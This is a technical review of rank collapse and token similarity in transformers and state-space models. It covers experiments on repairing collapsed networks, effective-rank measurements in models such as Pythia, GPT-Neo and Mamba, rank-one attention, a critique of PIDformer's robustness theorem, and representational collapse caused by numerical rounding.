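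The KiteNorm training method multiplies each contribution by 1/(2L), adds a penalty to the loss when the variance exceeds one, and normalises the input of each attention and feed-forward layer. In 48-layer language models, it reached a perplexity of 19.1, compared with 20.2 for Pre-Norm with GPT-2's initialisation and 24.8 for ordinary Post-Norm. Without the variance penalty, a 96-layer model became unstable late in training and diverged. These comparisons show that the method stabilises training, but not how much of the gain comes from avoiding collapse.

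For 24 layers, the factor 1/(2L) is 0.02, while 1/√L is 0.20. In 24-layer Post-Norm models that already had the variance penalty, training with a factor of 0.05 gave the best perplexity but diverged at the highest learning rate, while training with 0.02 remained stable. The 1/√L scaling that protects tokens at initialisation would therefore probably be too weak for Post-Norm training at high learning rates.

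Peri-Norm models, like Post-Norm ones, can collapse during training. Peri-Norm normalises the input and output of each attention and feed-forward layer, but not the skip path. In a 12-layer Peri-Norm model trained with the same high learning rate, Trochelmann and colleagues found a clear tendency towards collapse in every layer after the first.

### Trying to repair a collapsed network

In *Force without transmission*, Martin Hofmann and Patrick Mäder tested whether a collapsed network can recover. They trained Pre-Norm language models with 12 or 24 layers for 1,500 steps, then reduced the strength of the skip connections from 1 to 0.02 over another 1,500. They counted a model as collapsed when the centred stable rank of its last layer (Σσ²/σ_1² after subtracting the mean token) fell below 1.5. Eighteen models stayed collapsed long enough to test.

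The loss is more informative than the centred rank, which does not measure how far apart the tokens are. In the main experiment, the collapsed models had a loss between 7.55 and 7.63. Predicting from token frequencies alone would give 7.64, so these models had lost almost all ability to use context. None recovered in 4,000 further steps without treatment.

Hofmann and Mäder then added loss terms that reward token diversity. One was a penalty whose gradient fades as the rank approaches one, another was a hinge whose gradient does not fade at collapse, and a third penalised cosine similarity. None of the 18 models recovered with any of them. For eight models, they also made the hinge up to ten times stronger and exempted it from the usual limit on gradient size, but this did not help.

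The hinge was not too weak overall. Its gradient was about 9% as large as that of the prediction loss, or 31% at four times the strength. But it did not reach the layers that completed the collapse. In the 12-layer models, the gradients on the query, key and value weights were:

| Source of the gradient | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss, healthy model | about 0.07 | about 0.07 |
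| Prediction loss, collapsed model | 0.00000001 | 0.008 |
| Hinge, collapsed model | 0.34 | 0.0006 |

The hinge restored diversity in the first layer, but later layers removed it. Most of the remaining gradient from the prediction loss went to the value weights. In 17 of the 18 models, the query and key weights of every layer received a gradient below 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy models. Adam can enlarge small gradients, but it can hardly enlarge ones this small. A gradient of 10⁻⁶ spread over a layer's 32,768 query and key weights is typically about 6 × 10⁻⁹ per weight, which is less than the 10⁻⁸ that Adam usually adds to its divisor.

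Restoring the skip connections worked. When Hofmann and Mäder set their strength back to 1, the query and key gradients rose at once by a factor of about ten million or more, before any weight had changed. All 18 models regained their rank when the strength returned to 1 gradually. However, it had to rise far above the level at which the collapse had begun:

| Skip strength after an immediate switch | Models that regained their rank |
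|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 of 8 |
| 0.3 | 7 of 8 |
| 0.6 | 8 of 8 |

Waiting made recovery harder, for unknown reasons. Most 24-layer models recovered at a skip strength of 0.3 without a delay, but none did after 500 or more additional steps in the collapsed state. Models that regained their rank still had a loss 0.21 to 0.56 higher than healthy models at the same step, perhaps partly because they had lost training time.

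The added loss terms failed while the skip strength stayed at 0.02, so the cause of the collapse was still present. The experiment used only small models, and it did not test whether the terms could repair a collapse that persists with normal skip connections.

A burst of high learning rate had a different effect. Hofmann and Mäder multiplied the learning rate of eight healthy 24-layer models with normal skip connections by 16 for 200 steps. The rank fell below 1.5 within ten steps, but the query and key weights still received gradients of at least 0.00019. All eight models regained their rank without treatment after 1,110 to 3,540 steps. With a multiplier of 32, the rank rose again but did not recover fully within 4,000 steps. The models that regained their rank still had a final loss about 0.9 to 1.0 higher than copies without the burst.

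The contrast supports the gradient explanation, but the size of a model's query and key gradients did not predict how quickly it recovered after the burst. The model's loss at the end of the burst was a better predictor. The burst may also have produced a different kind of low rank, in which large differences remained along one direction. The centred rank would then also be close to one, but attention could still learn from the differences.

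### Effective rank during ordinary training

Rank also falls early in training in healthy models. Billa tracked effective rank in six small transformers (405,000 to 151 million parameters) and in Pythia language models (160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters). In the small models, it dropped within the first 200 to 1,000 steps. In Pythia, it fell by 50% to 90% within 32 to 256 steps and then partly recovered.

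Billa's effective rank is measured across many examples at once, not across the tokens of one sequence. Each Pythia test used 16 to 200 texts. For general text, the largest Pythia model's effective rank reached 520 with only 200 texts, so the matrix must have contained several tokens from each text. A fall in effective rank could therefore mean that tokens within a text became more alike, that different texts became more alike, or both.

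In the small models, the deepest layers lost the most. For modular arithmetic, the lowest effective rank in the first and last layers was:

| Layers in the model | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 10.4 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 14.8 | 2.3 |

After the model learned the task, the middle layers recovered but the last layer stayed compressed. Billa describes the collapse as spreading from the output towards the input, but these minimum values show only that later layers collapsed further, not the order in which they collapsed. A low value can also suit the task, since modular arithmetic can be represented as positions on a circle, which needs only two dimensions.

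Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found a similar early fall in Pythia and OLMo-2 models, while the learning rate was still rising. Effective rank then grew two- to threefold and later declined again. They used only the last token of each text, so their measure cannot detect rank collapse within a sequence. The late decline coincided with better question answering, further evidence that a falling effective rank need not be harmful.

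Hofmann and Mäder partly fill the gap with control runs in which they measured tokens within sequences. In 24 of 26 healthy small models with normal skip connections, the centred rank of the last layer fell below 1.5 during the first 160 steps. It recovered without help to at least half its normal value by step 550.

### What successful training rules out

The theorems of Noci and colleagues and of Giorlandino and Goldt describe untrained networks. They can show whether query and key weights are able to start learning, but not what the tokens will look like after training. A collapse during training can be brief and harmless, as in the healthy control runs, or lasting, as in the models with weakened skip connections.

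A language model that predicts text well cannot have identical token representations in its last layer. If it has also learned useful attention patterns, its query and key weights must have received usable gradients. A model that trains well has therefore avoided complete and lasting collapse, but its token representations may still be very similar. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, the output still depends on the query weights about 1% as strongly as on the value weights, and Adam can correct for an imbalance of that size.

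## Token diversity in trained models

Many pretrained language models have very similar tokens in their middle layers, but none of the models in the following studies shows full rank collapse. GPT-2 Medium came closest in Masumura and Taki's experiment, with the most common cosine similarity between tokens being 1 even in the last layer. The model still predicted text reasonably well, so the small remaining differences between tokens must have carried information. Most of the measurements are from open models released between 2019 and 2024 and may not apply to the newer hybrids.

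### Four models of similar size

Hoang and colleagues compared two transformers, GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B, with two SSMs, Mamba-2.8B and Mamba2-2.7B. All four learned from the same text collection, the Pile. The prompts were the document questions and key-value lists from their probe experiment, about 2,000 tokens long, with random 128-bit identifiers as keys and values. The average cosine similarity between tokens was roughly:

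| Model | Layers | In most layers | Near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 32 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Pythia | 32 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Mamba | 64 | 0.1 | Rises from layer 40, to 0.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 64 | 0.3 | Stays low |

The late drop in similarity in GPT-Neo rules out full collapse in its middle layers, since no later layer of a transformer can separate identical tokens. Even at a similarity of 0.9, tokens of equal length each still differ from the mean token by about 32% of that length.

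Hoang and colleagues conclude that transformers make tokens more similar in early layers and separate them again in later ones, while SSMs keep tokens distinct in early layers and make them more similar in deeper ones. However, only Mamba, not Mamba-2, shows this late rise in similarity, so it is not a general property of SSMs.

### What random weights show

Hoang and colleagues repeated the measurement with random weights to separate the effect of architecture from that of training. GPT-Neo's similarity was between 0.75 and 1 with or without training, while Mamba-2's was between 0 and 0.25 with random weights. They infer that over-smoothing is built into transformers but develops in SSMs during training.

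The GPT-Neo result fits the idealised Pre-Norm calculation for untrained networks, in which similarity reached 0.96 after 12 layers. But a large shared offset could produce the same similarity in a trained model, and the study does not compare unrelated prompts, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

The inference about SSMs is weaker. Mamba-2's token similarity is about 0.3 after training, barely higher than before. Mamba's tokens do become similar in late layers, but Mamba was not tested with random weights.

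Gates may explain why token similarity is so low in an untrained Mamba-2, because they can separate tokens that the recurrence has made alike. If the gate inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance one, two identical outputs of the recurrence have a cosine similarity of only about 0.12 after gating with SiLU, the function that Mamba uses.

Hoang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain their findings, but it concerns how far a single layer moves the tokens, not how similar the tokens are to each other. Under the theorem, a transformer layer moves random tokens further than a Mamba layer does. Their measurements do not consistently follow this order. The variation across layers was about 3.3 for Mamba-2 and 1.1 for Pythia, a transformer.

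### An apparently opposite result

Wang and colleagues used the normalised pairwise distance E to compare a Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters to a Pythia model of the same size. Mamba's tokens became alike faster with depth, in the outputs of both the mixing layers alone and the complete blocks. Pythia's E fell only mildly in deeper layers. In every Mamba block, the memory states were also more alike than the encoded tokens that entered the memory, as the smoothing theorem predicts.

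The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both find that Mamba's tokens become much more alike in deep layers. Wang and colleagues emphasise how quickly tokens become alike, while Hoang and colleagues emphasise how alike they are in most layers. The studies conflict most clearly on Pythia, whose tokens become less alike near the final layer in one study and slightly more alike in the other.

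A very long first token could produce both results. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first token in Pythia models with 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its earlier length, and that token lengths become more equal again in the last layers. Such a token dominates E but hardly affects the average cosine similarity. Take 2,000 tokens, where the first is perpendicular to all the others and the others have length one:

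| Length of the first token | Similarity among the other tokens | Average cosine | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

If Pythia's middle layers resemble the row with length 1,000 and its last layer resembles the bottom row, the tokens seem to become less alike by average cosine, which falls from 0.70 to 0.30, but more alike by E, which falls from 0.999 to 0.70. Measuring both quantities without the first token would test this explanation, but neither study reports doing so.

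The studies may also have measured different vectors. Hoang and colleagues compared each token with itself one layer later. In GPT-Neo, the cosine similarity was close to 1 until the last layers, as expected when a skip connection carries the old vector forward. In Mamba-2, the similarity stayed between 0.2 and 0.4 until layer 51. If token lengths stay roughly constant, each of those layers would have to add a vector 1.1 to 1.3 times as long as the old one and cancel much of it.

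That would be strange behaviour for a model with skip connections. A simpler explanation is that the SSM vectors were block outputs, taken before the skip connection adds the old token. This is a conjecture, since the formulas in the paper include the skip path. If it is right, the paper compares the full token vectors in transformers with only the latest block's contributions in SSMs, and gates alone could make those contributions look diverse.

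The choice of text also affects the average similarity between tokens. Lists of identifiers raise it because they repeat the same punctuation and word pieces, and repeated pieces enter a model with the same or nearly the same vector. Wang and colleagues do not state which texts or sequence lengths they used for their comparison. The studies differ too much to support a general ranking of transformers and SSMs by token diversity.

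### Probe accuracy does not follow similarity

If similar tokens harmed a model, its layers should hold less usable information where the tokens are most alike. The linear probes of Hoang and colleagues, which had to identify the relevant document or key from the last token's vector, do not show this. For prompts of about 2,000 tokens, accuracy in per cent was:

| Model | Task | Best layer | Last layer |
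|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | Documents | 69.5 | 43.5 |
| GPT-Neo | Key-value pairs | 89.1 | 62.7 |
| Mamba-2 | Documents | 34.5 | 24.2 |
| Mamba-2 | Key-value pairs | 88.6 | 52.2 |

On the document task, accuracy peaked around layer 10 in both Pythia and GPT-Neo. GPT-Neo was less accurate at its last layer than at this peak, although the last layer's tokens were much more diverse. In Mamba-2, accuracy peaked between layers 4 and 14 and then fell, although token similarity stayed low. In Mamba, accuracy peaked around layer 28 or later and then fell more gradually, while token similarity rose steeply from layer 40. Accuracy therefore fell towards the end whether tokens were becoming less alike, staying distinct or becoming more alike.

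The last layer's output is used to predict the next token of the answer, so it no longer has to identify which document or key the answer came from. This probably explains much of the decline.

Hoang and colleagues say that SSMs lose less accuracy than transformers between the best layer and the last. That is true of the document task, but Mamba-2 loses 36.4 points on key-value pairs, which is more than either of GPT-Neo's losses.

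According to Hoang and colleagues, Skean and colleagues had already found that the middle layers of both architectures often hold more task-relevant information than the last layer. High similarity in the middle of a model is therefore compatible with good representations, though this does not show that the similarity helps.

### Compression in the middle layers

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applied their entropy measure to six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, using 7,500 mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The entropy is low when a few directions dominate the token matrix. It dropped sharply at the same layer where the first token's vector became extremely long. Layer-to-layer changes in the entropy and in the vector's length had an average correlation of −0.9.

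Within each model, this happened at the same layer regardless of the prompt, such as layer 5 in Pythia-410M. The pattern appeared early in training, after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether the long token causes the compression by removing what the first feed-forward layer of LLaMA3-8B adds to the first token. That token then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Attention sinks, meaning heads that direct much of their attention to the first token, also disappeared. Some other models lengthen the token in several stages, and there the compression vanished only when the researchers removed all of them.

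One outlier token thus causes most of the low entropy in these models, and the low entropy does not mean that the other tokens have merged. The experiment does not show how similar the other tokens are. An entropy of 0.5 bits would correspond to an effective rank of only 1.4, but the paper's plots label the entropy as normalised. If it is, the effective rank would be higher.

GPT-Neo's average cosine of 0.9 needs another explanation, because only 0.1% of the pairs in a prompt of 2,000 tokens include the first token.

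Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that the compression is useful. In their account, roughly the first 20% of layers mix information broadly. In the middle layers, the heads attend to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, so attention adds almost nothing and mixing nearly stops. In roughly the last 15%, the token vectors become more similar in length and attention becomes more local. A middle layer could then have a very low effective rank while keeping the other tokens from being averaged further.

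They support this account with evidence that tasks that use a model's vectors directly, such as classification, work best during the compressed phase, while text generation benefits from the full depth. The intervention on LLaMA3-8B shows what causes the compression, but it does not show that the compression improves performance on these tasks.

The best layer appears to be slightly different in Evo, a model of DNA sequences. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Evo's effective rank peaks at layers 9 and 10, then drops at layer 11, where the first token's vector grows. It recommends layer 10, just before this compression, for predicting antibiotic resistance. But the choice is based partly on the rank measurements themselves and partly on numerical stability, so it is not independent evidence that compression harms the representation.

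### Attention matrices of rank one

Low rank is also common in the attention matrices of trained models. In *When Attention Collapses*, Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) counted how many singular values of each matrix are needed to reach 90% of the sum of their squares. They averaged this count over 100 sequences of 100 tokens and called a layer "lazy" if the average was one for every head. In their 48-layer GPT-2 XLarge, 22 of the last 24 layers were lazy, compared with only 3 of the last 12 in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium.

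Newer models had many heads with a rank close to one, but not necessarily whole layers of them. The share of such heads was about 50% in LLaMA-3 8B, 58% in OLMo-1B and 75% in Falcon-7B.

Under a causal mask, these heads cannot be averaging almost uniformly over the sequence, which is part of how Sanyal and colleagues describe them. The first row of M is always (1, 0, …, 0), and a row-stochastic matrix of rank one has equal rows, so at exactly rank one every token attends only to the first. Uniform causal attention over 100 tokens would fail their 90% test, because the square of its largest singular value is less than 78% of the sum of all the squared singular values. Their own follow-up measurement agrees with this, since nearly all of the squared attention weight in many deep layers lay in a single column.

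With a skip connection, a rank-one attention head adds the same vector to every token, as uniform attention does, so it does not reduce the differences between tokens. If that vector is close to zero, the tokens hardly change. Rank-one attention is therefore not evidence of rank collapse in the token matrix, and it may be a way to avoid it.

Attention concentrated on one token can leave a head unable to learn. Sanyal and colleagues prove that if every token gives at least 1 − ε of its attention to the same token, at most a fraction 2ε of the gradient remains after it passes back through the softmax. For ε = 0.01, that is at most 2%. Identical tokens also cause vanishing gradients, but this effect can occur even when all tokens are distinct.

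### What it costs to do without these layers

Sanyal and colleagues tested whether lazy layers contain anything useful by training four-layer models initialized from different parts of a trained 12-layer GPT-2 Small. The final losses were 3.22 for layers 1–4, 3.19 for layers 5–8, 3.23 for the lazy layers 9–12 and 3.25 for random weights. They conclude that lazy layers are about as useful as random ones. But all the differences are small, and the loss for the lazy layers was closer to the loss for layers 1–4 than to the loss for random weights. Layers 9–12 also received raw word vectors in this test, although they had learned to process the output of eight earlier layers.

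Their main experiment shows that a model can do without much of its depth. They copied the early layers of a trained GPT-2 into a shorter model, continued training, and added layers if the loss was still too high. The validation losses were:

| Model | Full depth | Shorter, from copied layers | Shorter, from random weights | Shorter, from random weights, twice the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 24 → 16 layers | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.86 | 2.83 |
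| Large, 36 → 18 layers | 2.85 | 2.80 | 2.97 | 2.84 |
| XLarge, 48 → 24 layers | 2.65 | 2.64 | 2.69 | 2.62 |

The shorter models matched or slightly beat the full ones after at least 100,000 training steps beyond the 100,000 that had produced the copied layers. The Medium model needed three such rounds, with 12, 14 and 16 layers. The results therefore do not show the effect of deleting the lazy layers from a finished model without retraining it.

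The column for twice the steps is the fairest comparison for the Large and XLarge models, because the copied layers had also been trained for 200,000 steps in total. Copying layers still helped the Large model, but the XLarge model did slightly better when trained from random weights, so its benefit from a shorter network does not depend on inheriting good early layers.

The deep models may also have been undertrained. The Large and XLarge models were each trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 39 billion for the Medium model, and the full Large model had a higher final loss than the full Medium model despite having twice as many parameters. With more data, the late layers might have become more useful. The losses show that some layers in these particular models contributed little, but not that rank-one attention was the cause.

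### Compressing attention makes tokens more alike

Engineers can compress the attention weights, instead of removing layers, by keeping only the largest singular values of each matrix. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (Kalvakolanu, 2026) reports that in a pretrained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, keeping an eighth of the singular values lowered the effective rank of the tokens at layer 8 from 4.21 to 3.55 and raised their average cosine similarity from 0.61 to 0.69. Two other small pretrained models changed in the same direction.

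Attention also became more spread out, which fits the finding by Súkeník and colleagues that denser attention raises similarity in most models. In an untrained eight-layer transformer, the same compression instead raised the effective rank of the last layer from 17 to 40.

Compression also makes the attention output smaller. To isolate this effect, Kalvakolanu scaled down the value and output weights by the same amount without discarding any singular values. The effective rank then fell only from 3.16 to 3.12, compared with 2.93 under full compression. The discarded directions therefore mattered more than the smaller output. Some of the weaker directions in trained attention seem to help keep tokens apart.

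The measurements used only a few sentences, and the uncompressed model's effective rank at layer 8 was 4.21 in one experiment and 3.16 in another. This gap is larger than the drop that compression caused in either experiment, so the evidence that compression lowers effective rank is stronger than the evidence for how much it does.

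## Does collapse make a model more sensitive to its input?

On its own, collapse tends to make a model's output less sensitive to its input, including to changes that should affect the output. If every token ends up with the same average, neither a typing error in one word nor a "not" that reverses the meaning of the sentence has much effect. Whether this makes the model less robust depends on what we measure.

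### Three kinds of sensitivity

One measure of a model's sensitivity is how far its output moves when its input changes slightly. A Lipschitz constant puts an upper limit on this movement. Another measure is how much accuracy the model loses when noise or an adversary alters its input. A model can also fail by being too insensitive, treating two inputs alike when they require different answers.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture never changes its output and loses no accuracy under noise, but it is useless. Output change and accuracy loss can also differ when a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a score. If its scores are 0.01 and −0.01, noise that shifts them by 0.02 can reverse its answers and lower its accuracy. A classifier with scores of 10 and −10 keeps the same answers even when noise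 shifts its scores by 5, which is 250 times as far.

### How averaging treats a disturbance

Suppose four tokens hold the numbers 4, 0, 2 and 2. Attention can make them identical in one step, either by averaging them, which gives 2 everywhere, or by copying the first token to every position, which gives 4 everywhere. The table shows how each kind of collapse affects a change in the input. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the four tokens.

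| Change to the input | Size before mixing | After averaging | After copying the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to the first token | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Add 1 to the second token | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Add independent noise with standard deviation 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Add 1 to every token | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Swap the first two tokens | 5.7 | 0 | 8 |

Averaging the four tokens spreads a change in one token over all of them, at a quarter of its original size. Independent noise partly cancels, so its standard deviation in each token falls from 1 to 1/2. With 196 tokens, a common number of patches for a vision transformer, it would fall to 1/14. Averaging does not shrink a shift that all tokens share, so an adversary who can alter every token slightly can avoid this protection.

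The averaged output is also the same before and after the swap. This is harmless if the model only has to name the object in a picture, but not if token order matters.

In general, complete collapse replaces every token with the same weighted average, πᵀX, where the weights in π sum to one. Changing token j by δ then moves every output by π_j δ. No output can move further than the largest change to any input token, but if all the weight is on one token, changing that token by δ moves all n outputs by δ. The total size of the change can therefore grow by a factor of up to √n, as it does in the last column.

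Removing differences within an input can make different inputs easier to distinguish. In *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, replacing more attention heads with I − M sharply reduced the share of variance within each image and increased the share between classes. With all twelve heads replaced, accuracy on CIFAR100 rose from 75.1% to 77.0%. These results are for clean images, so they do not show how the smoother model handles noise.

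Partial collapse shrinks signal and noise together. In the three-token example from the first section, each layer reduces all differences between tokens to a quarter of their previous size, including the part that comes from noise. A later layer that magnifies the differences restores signal and noise in their original proportion. Collapse causes errors only in combination with another mechanism, such as new noise that enters after the differences have shrunk.

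### The argument from control theory

Nguyen, Uribe and colleagues (2024), in *PIDformer*, nevertheless argue that attention causes both collapse and fragility. They define robustness as the ability to perform well despite noise, unfamiliar data or attacks, and add that the output should stay relatively unchanged when the input changes. Their argument has five steps:

1. An attention layer is one step of a dynamical system that receives no input from outside. They derive this system from the functional J, as in the work on NeuTRENO.
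2. The mixing matrix M is the same in every layer.
3. The system therefore ends in a state of rank one, in which all tokens are identical.
4. This end state depends on the initial values, so any disturbance of the input changes the output.
5. The model is therefore not robust.

With V for the matrix of token values and V0 for its initial state, the system is

```
dV/dt  =  M V − V

V(t)  →  1 (πᵀ V0)
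```

A step of size one replaces V with V + (M V − V) = M V, which is attention without skip connections or value weights. Nguyen, Uribe and colleagues call the system a state-space model in the control-theory sense, but it is not an SSM like Mamba. They justify keeping M fixed by citing earlier findings that attention matrices in deep transformers remain similar after the first layers.

The first three steps are correct for the idealised network used in the low-pass argument. The fourth is wrong as stated, because a disturbance E changes the end state by 1 (πᵀ E), which is zero whenever the weighted average of the disturbance is zero. For example, with four equally weighted tokens, adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second has no effect. For each feature, the end state responds to only one of n independent directions of change.

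The fifth step fails because the end state can depend on the input without amplifying disturbances to it. The end state is a weighted average, so none of its entries can change by more than the largest entry of the disturbance. It does depend on the input, as the output of any useful model must. Nguyen, Uribe and colleagues write that the end state should be "independent of any perturbation of the input". Taken literally, this would require the same output for a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog, since a large enough perturbation turns one into the other.

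### Feedback from the first layer

PIDformer adds a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller to attention. Engineers use such controllers to keep a quantity, such as the temperature of an oven, close to a target. Here the target F is the matrix of first-layer values, multiplied by a constant β between 0 and 1:

```
e  =  F − V          F = β V0

dV/dt  =  M V − V  +  λ_P e  +  λ_I ∫ e dt  +  λ_D de/dt
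```

The error e is what the tokens have lost relative to the target. The proportional term pulls them back in proportion to the current error, like NeuTRENO's fidelity term. The integral term adds up the errors of all layers so far, so it keeps growing if a loss persists. The derivative term responds to how fast the error changes, which slows the tokens' movement. In the network itself, each layer's attention output becomes

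```
output_i  =  Σ_j M_ij v_j  +  λ_P e_i  +  λ_I (sum of e_i over all layers so far)
                           +  λ_D (e_i − e_i in the previous layer)
```

When λ_P and λ_I are equal, the proportional and integral terms correspond to Bregman iteration, an image-restoration method that repeatedly adds back the detail that smoothing removes.

The proportional term alone is enough to prevent collapse in this system. The end state has the same form as NeuTRENO's, with β as an additional factor. A pattern with eigenvalue λ settles at the following multiple of its initial size:

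```
β λ_P / (λ_P + 1 − λ)
```

For the constant pattern, λ is 1 and the multiple is β. For β = 1 and λ_P = 0.8, any other pattern with a real λ keeps at least 29% of its size. For such patterns, this is a stronger result than that of Nguyen, Uribe and colleagues, who prove only that the end state has the same exact rank as F, so the surviving differences could be arbitrarily small. The derivative term affects only how quickly the tokens approach the end state, not the end state itself.

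### What the robustness theorem guarantees

The robustness theorem covers the proportional term. If no entry of the disturbance exceeds ε̄, then no entry of the end state changes by more than β ε̄. To keep the change below a chosen limit δ, it is enough to set

```
β  ≤  δ / ε̄
```

Without feedback, no entry changes by more than ε̄, because the end state is a weighted average. The guaranteed improvement therefore comes entirely from β. But the end state is proportional to β, so a small β shrinks the differences between images and the noise by the same factor. Suppose two images differ by 1 in some entry of the end state and noise changes that entry by 0.1. Scaling by β = 0.01 reduces these to 0.01 and 0.001, so the noise is still a tenth of the difference. Multiplying the output of an ordinary collapsed network by 0.01 would give the same guarantee.

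It is also unclear which β the tested models used. PIDformer's defining formula uses the first-layer values unscaled, which means β = 1. At that value, the theorem guarantees nothing beyond what the system without feedback already provides. But the paper's experimental settings list β = 0.1 for ImageNet classification, 1 for image segmentation and 0.3 for language modelling.

The analysis of the full controller contains an error. To remove the integral, Nguyen, Uribe and colleagues differentiate the whole equation, which should give

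```
(1 + λ_D) V''  =  (M − (1 + λ_P) I) V'  +  λ_I (F − V)
```

They replace the last term with −λ_I V. F is constant, but its integral grows steadily with time, so differentiating the integral must leave F in the equation. Without F, the system ends at zero for every input. This end state is unaffected by noise only because it is unaffected by the image. With F, the system comes to rest at V = F, so every token returns to its scaled first-layer value and attention has no lasting effect.

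The three end states respond differently to a change in one token. Suppose that attention is uniform, β is 1, and the first of four tokens changes by 1:

| Feedback | Change in the first token | Change in each other token | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Proportional, λ_P = 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Proportional, integral and derivative | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Feedback preserves the differences between tokens by letting more of the input through, including the disturbance. It may still improve accuracy under noise, because the differences between classes also come through more strongly. That improvement would come from telling inputs apart more easily, not from the stability that the theorem describes.

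The step from continuous time to layers causes another problem. Nguyen, Uribe and colleagues prove that the controlled system is stable for any positive λ_P, λ_I and λ_D, and this conclusion holds even with F restored. A network, however, moves in steps of size one, and strong feedback can overshoot. With uniform attention, the ImageNet settings of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05, and β = 1, a deviation that starts at 1 goes through the values

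```
1,  0,  1.35,  −0.02,  1.72,  −0.19,  2.12,  −0.50, ...
```

and the swings eventually grow by about 16% per layer. The tested models also had skip connections, normalisation and learned weights, so they need not behave this way. But the theorem's guarantee of stability does not carry over to them, and PIDformer's better scores under corruption need another explanation.

*Optimal Control for Transformer Architectures* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also applies control theory to transformers and reports theoretical guarantees of robustness. Such a guarantee is informative only if it compares the effect of a disturbance with the differences the model needs to detect.

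### When rounding erases a difference

When the differences between inputs shrink, rounding can cause errors. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, and the rounding error does not shrink along with the differences. If a difference becomes small enough, two inputs can produce exactly the same vector, and no later layer can separate them.

*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino et al., 2024) proves that repeating the last token of a long prompt once more can leave the final vector at the last position almost unchanged. If the attention scores are bounded and information about position fades with distance, the difference between the two prompts' vectors shrinks to zero as the prompts grow. This happens because softmax spreads its weight over more tokens, so one additional token changes the average less. The skip connection does not keep the vectors apart, because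 both prompts end with the same token.

For example, suppose the prompt has a start token with the value 0, followed by k tokens with the value 1. Uniform attention gives the last token the average k/(k + 1). One more 1 changes this average by

```
(k+1)/(k+2)  −  k/(k+1)  =  1 / ((k+1)(k+2))
```

The precision of the number format determines when two successive values of k first round to the same number:

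| Number format | Significant binary digits | First pair of counts that become identical |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 4 | 4 and 5 |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 8 | 18 and 19 |
| 16-bit (half precision) | 11 | 51 and 52 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 4,140 and 4,141 |

A real model has many features and layers, and two prompts become indistinguishable only if all the numbers that later computations use are the same for both. The table still shows why Barbero, Banino and colleagues warn about quantisation, which makes models faster by storing numbers with fewer digits.

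They also measured the effect in Gemma 7B by asking it to count the ones in two sequences, one with an extra 1, and comparing the vectors in the last layer. At about 50 ones, the difference between the vectors was close to the limit of the number format's precision. With random digits in the sequence, the difference still tended to shrink with length, but more slowly. When they asked the model to copy a long string of ones, inserting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

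Barbero, Banino and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem may not cover Gemma, because its rotary position encoding does not always fade with distance. In a single untrained layer, however, the vectors converged at similar sequence lengths with all four position encodings they tried.

This representational collapse concerns the last tokens of two prompts, whereas rank collapse concerns all the tokens of one prompt. Under the causal mask, a token's vector does not depend on later tokens, so the last token of the shorter prompt has the same vector as the second-to-last token of the longer one. Comparing the last tokens of the two prompts is therefore the same as comparing the last two tokens of the longer prompt.

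*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) uses this to prove that rank collapse implies representational collapse. If the token deviation μ is below Δ/2, the last two tokens are less than Δ apart. The reverse is not true, because the last two tokens can be nearly identical while the others remain distinct. A model can therefore lose the difference between two long prompts without general rank collapse.

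### Copying and counting errors

Barbero, Banino and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5, a Google language model from 2024, for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero. When the row reached about 300 digits, the model began to answer "one". Finding a zero at the start of the row was considerably easier. A hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1 helped substantially, and so did replacing the ones with alternating ones and zeros.

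These errors resemble the third kind of failure, in which a model's output fails to reflect an input change that matters, but they are weak evidence of rounding. Barbero, Banino and colleagues could not measure Gemini's internal vectors, and their theorem covers a repeated last token, not a different one. The hint's success suggests that the model failed to attend to the zero, not that rounding had already erased it.

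On counting tasks, Gemini's errors grew quickly with sequence length. When asked to sum or count ones, it often answered 100 for sequences of about 100 or more elements, which suggests that it was giving a common number instead of counting.

Without a causal mask or position encoding, softmax attention preserves only the proportions of the tokens, so it can lose their count even with exact arithmetic. For example, the sequences 10 and 1100 produce the same vectors for their ones and zeros in every layer, although the second has twice as many of each. The count is lost when softmax divides by the sum of the weights, which can happen while the tokens within each sequence remain completely distinct.

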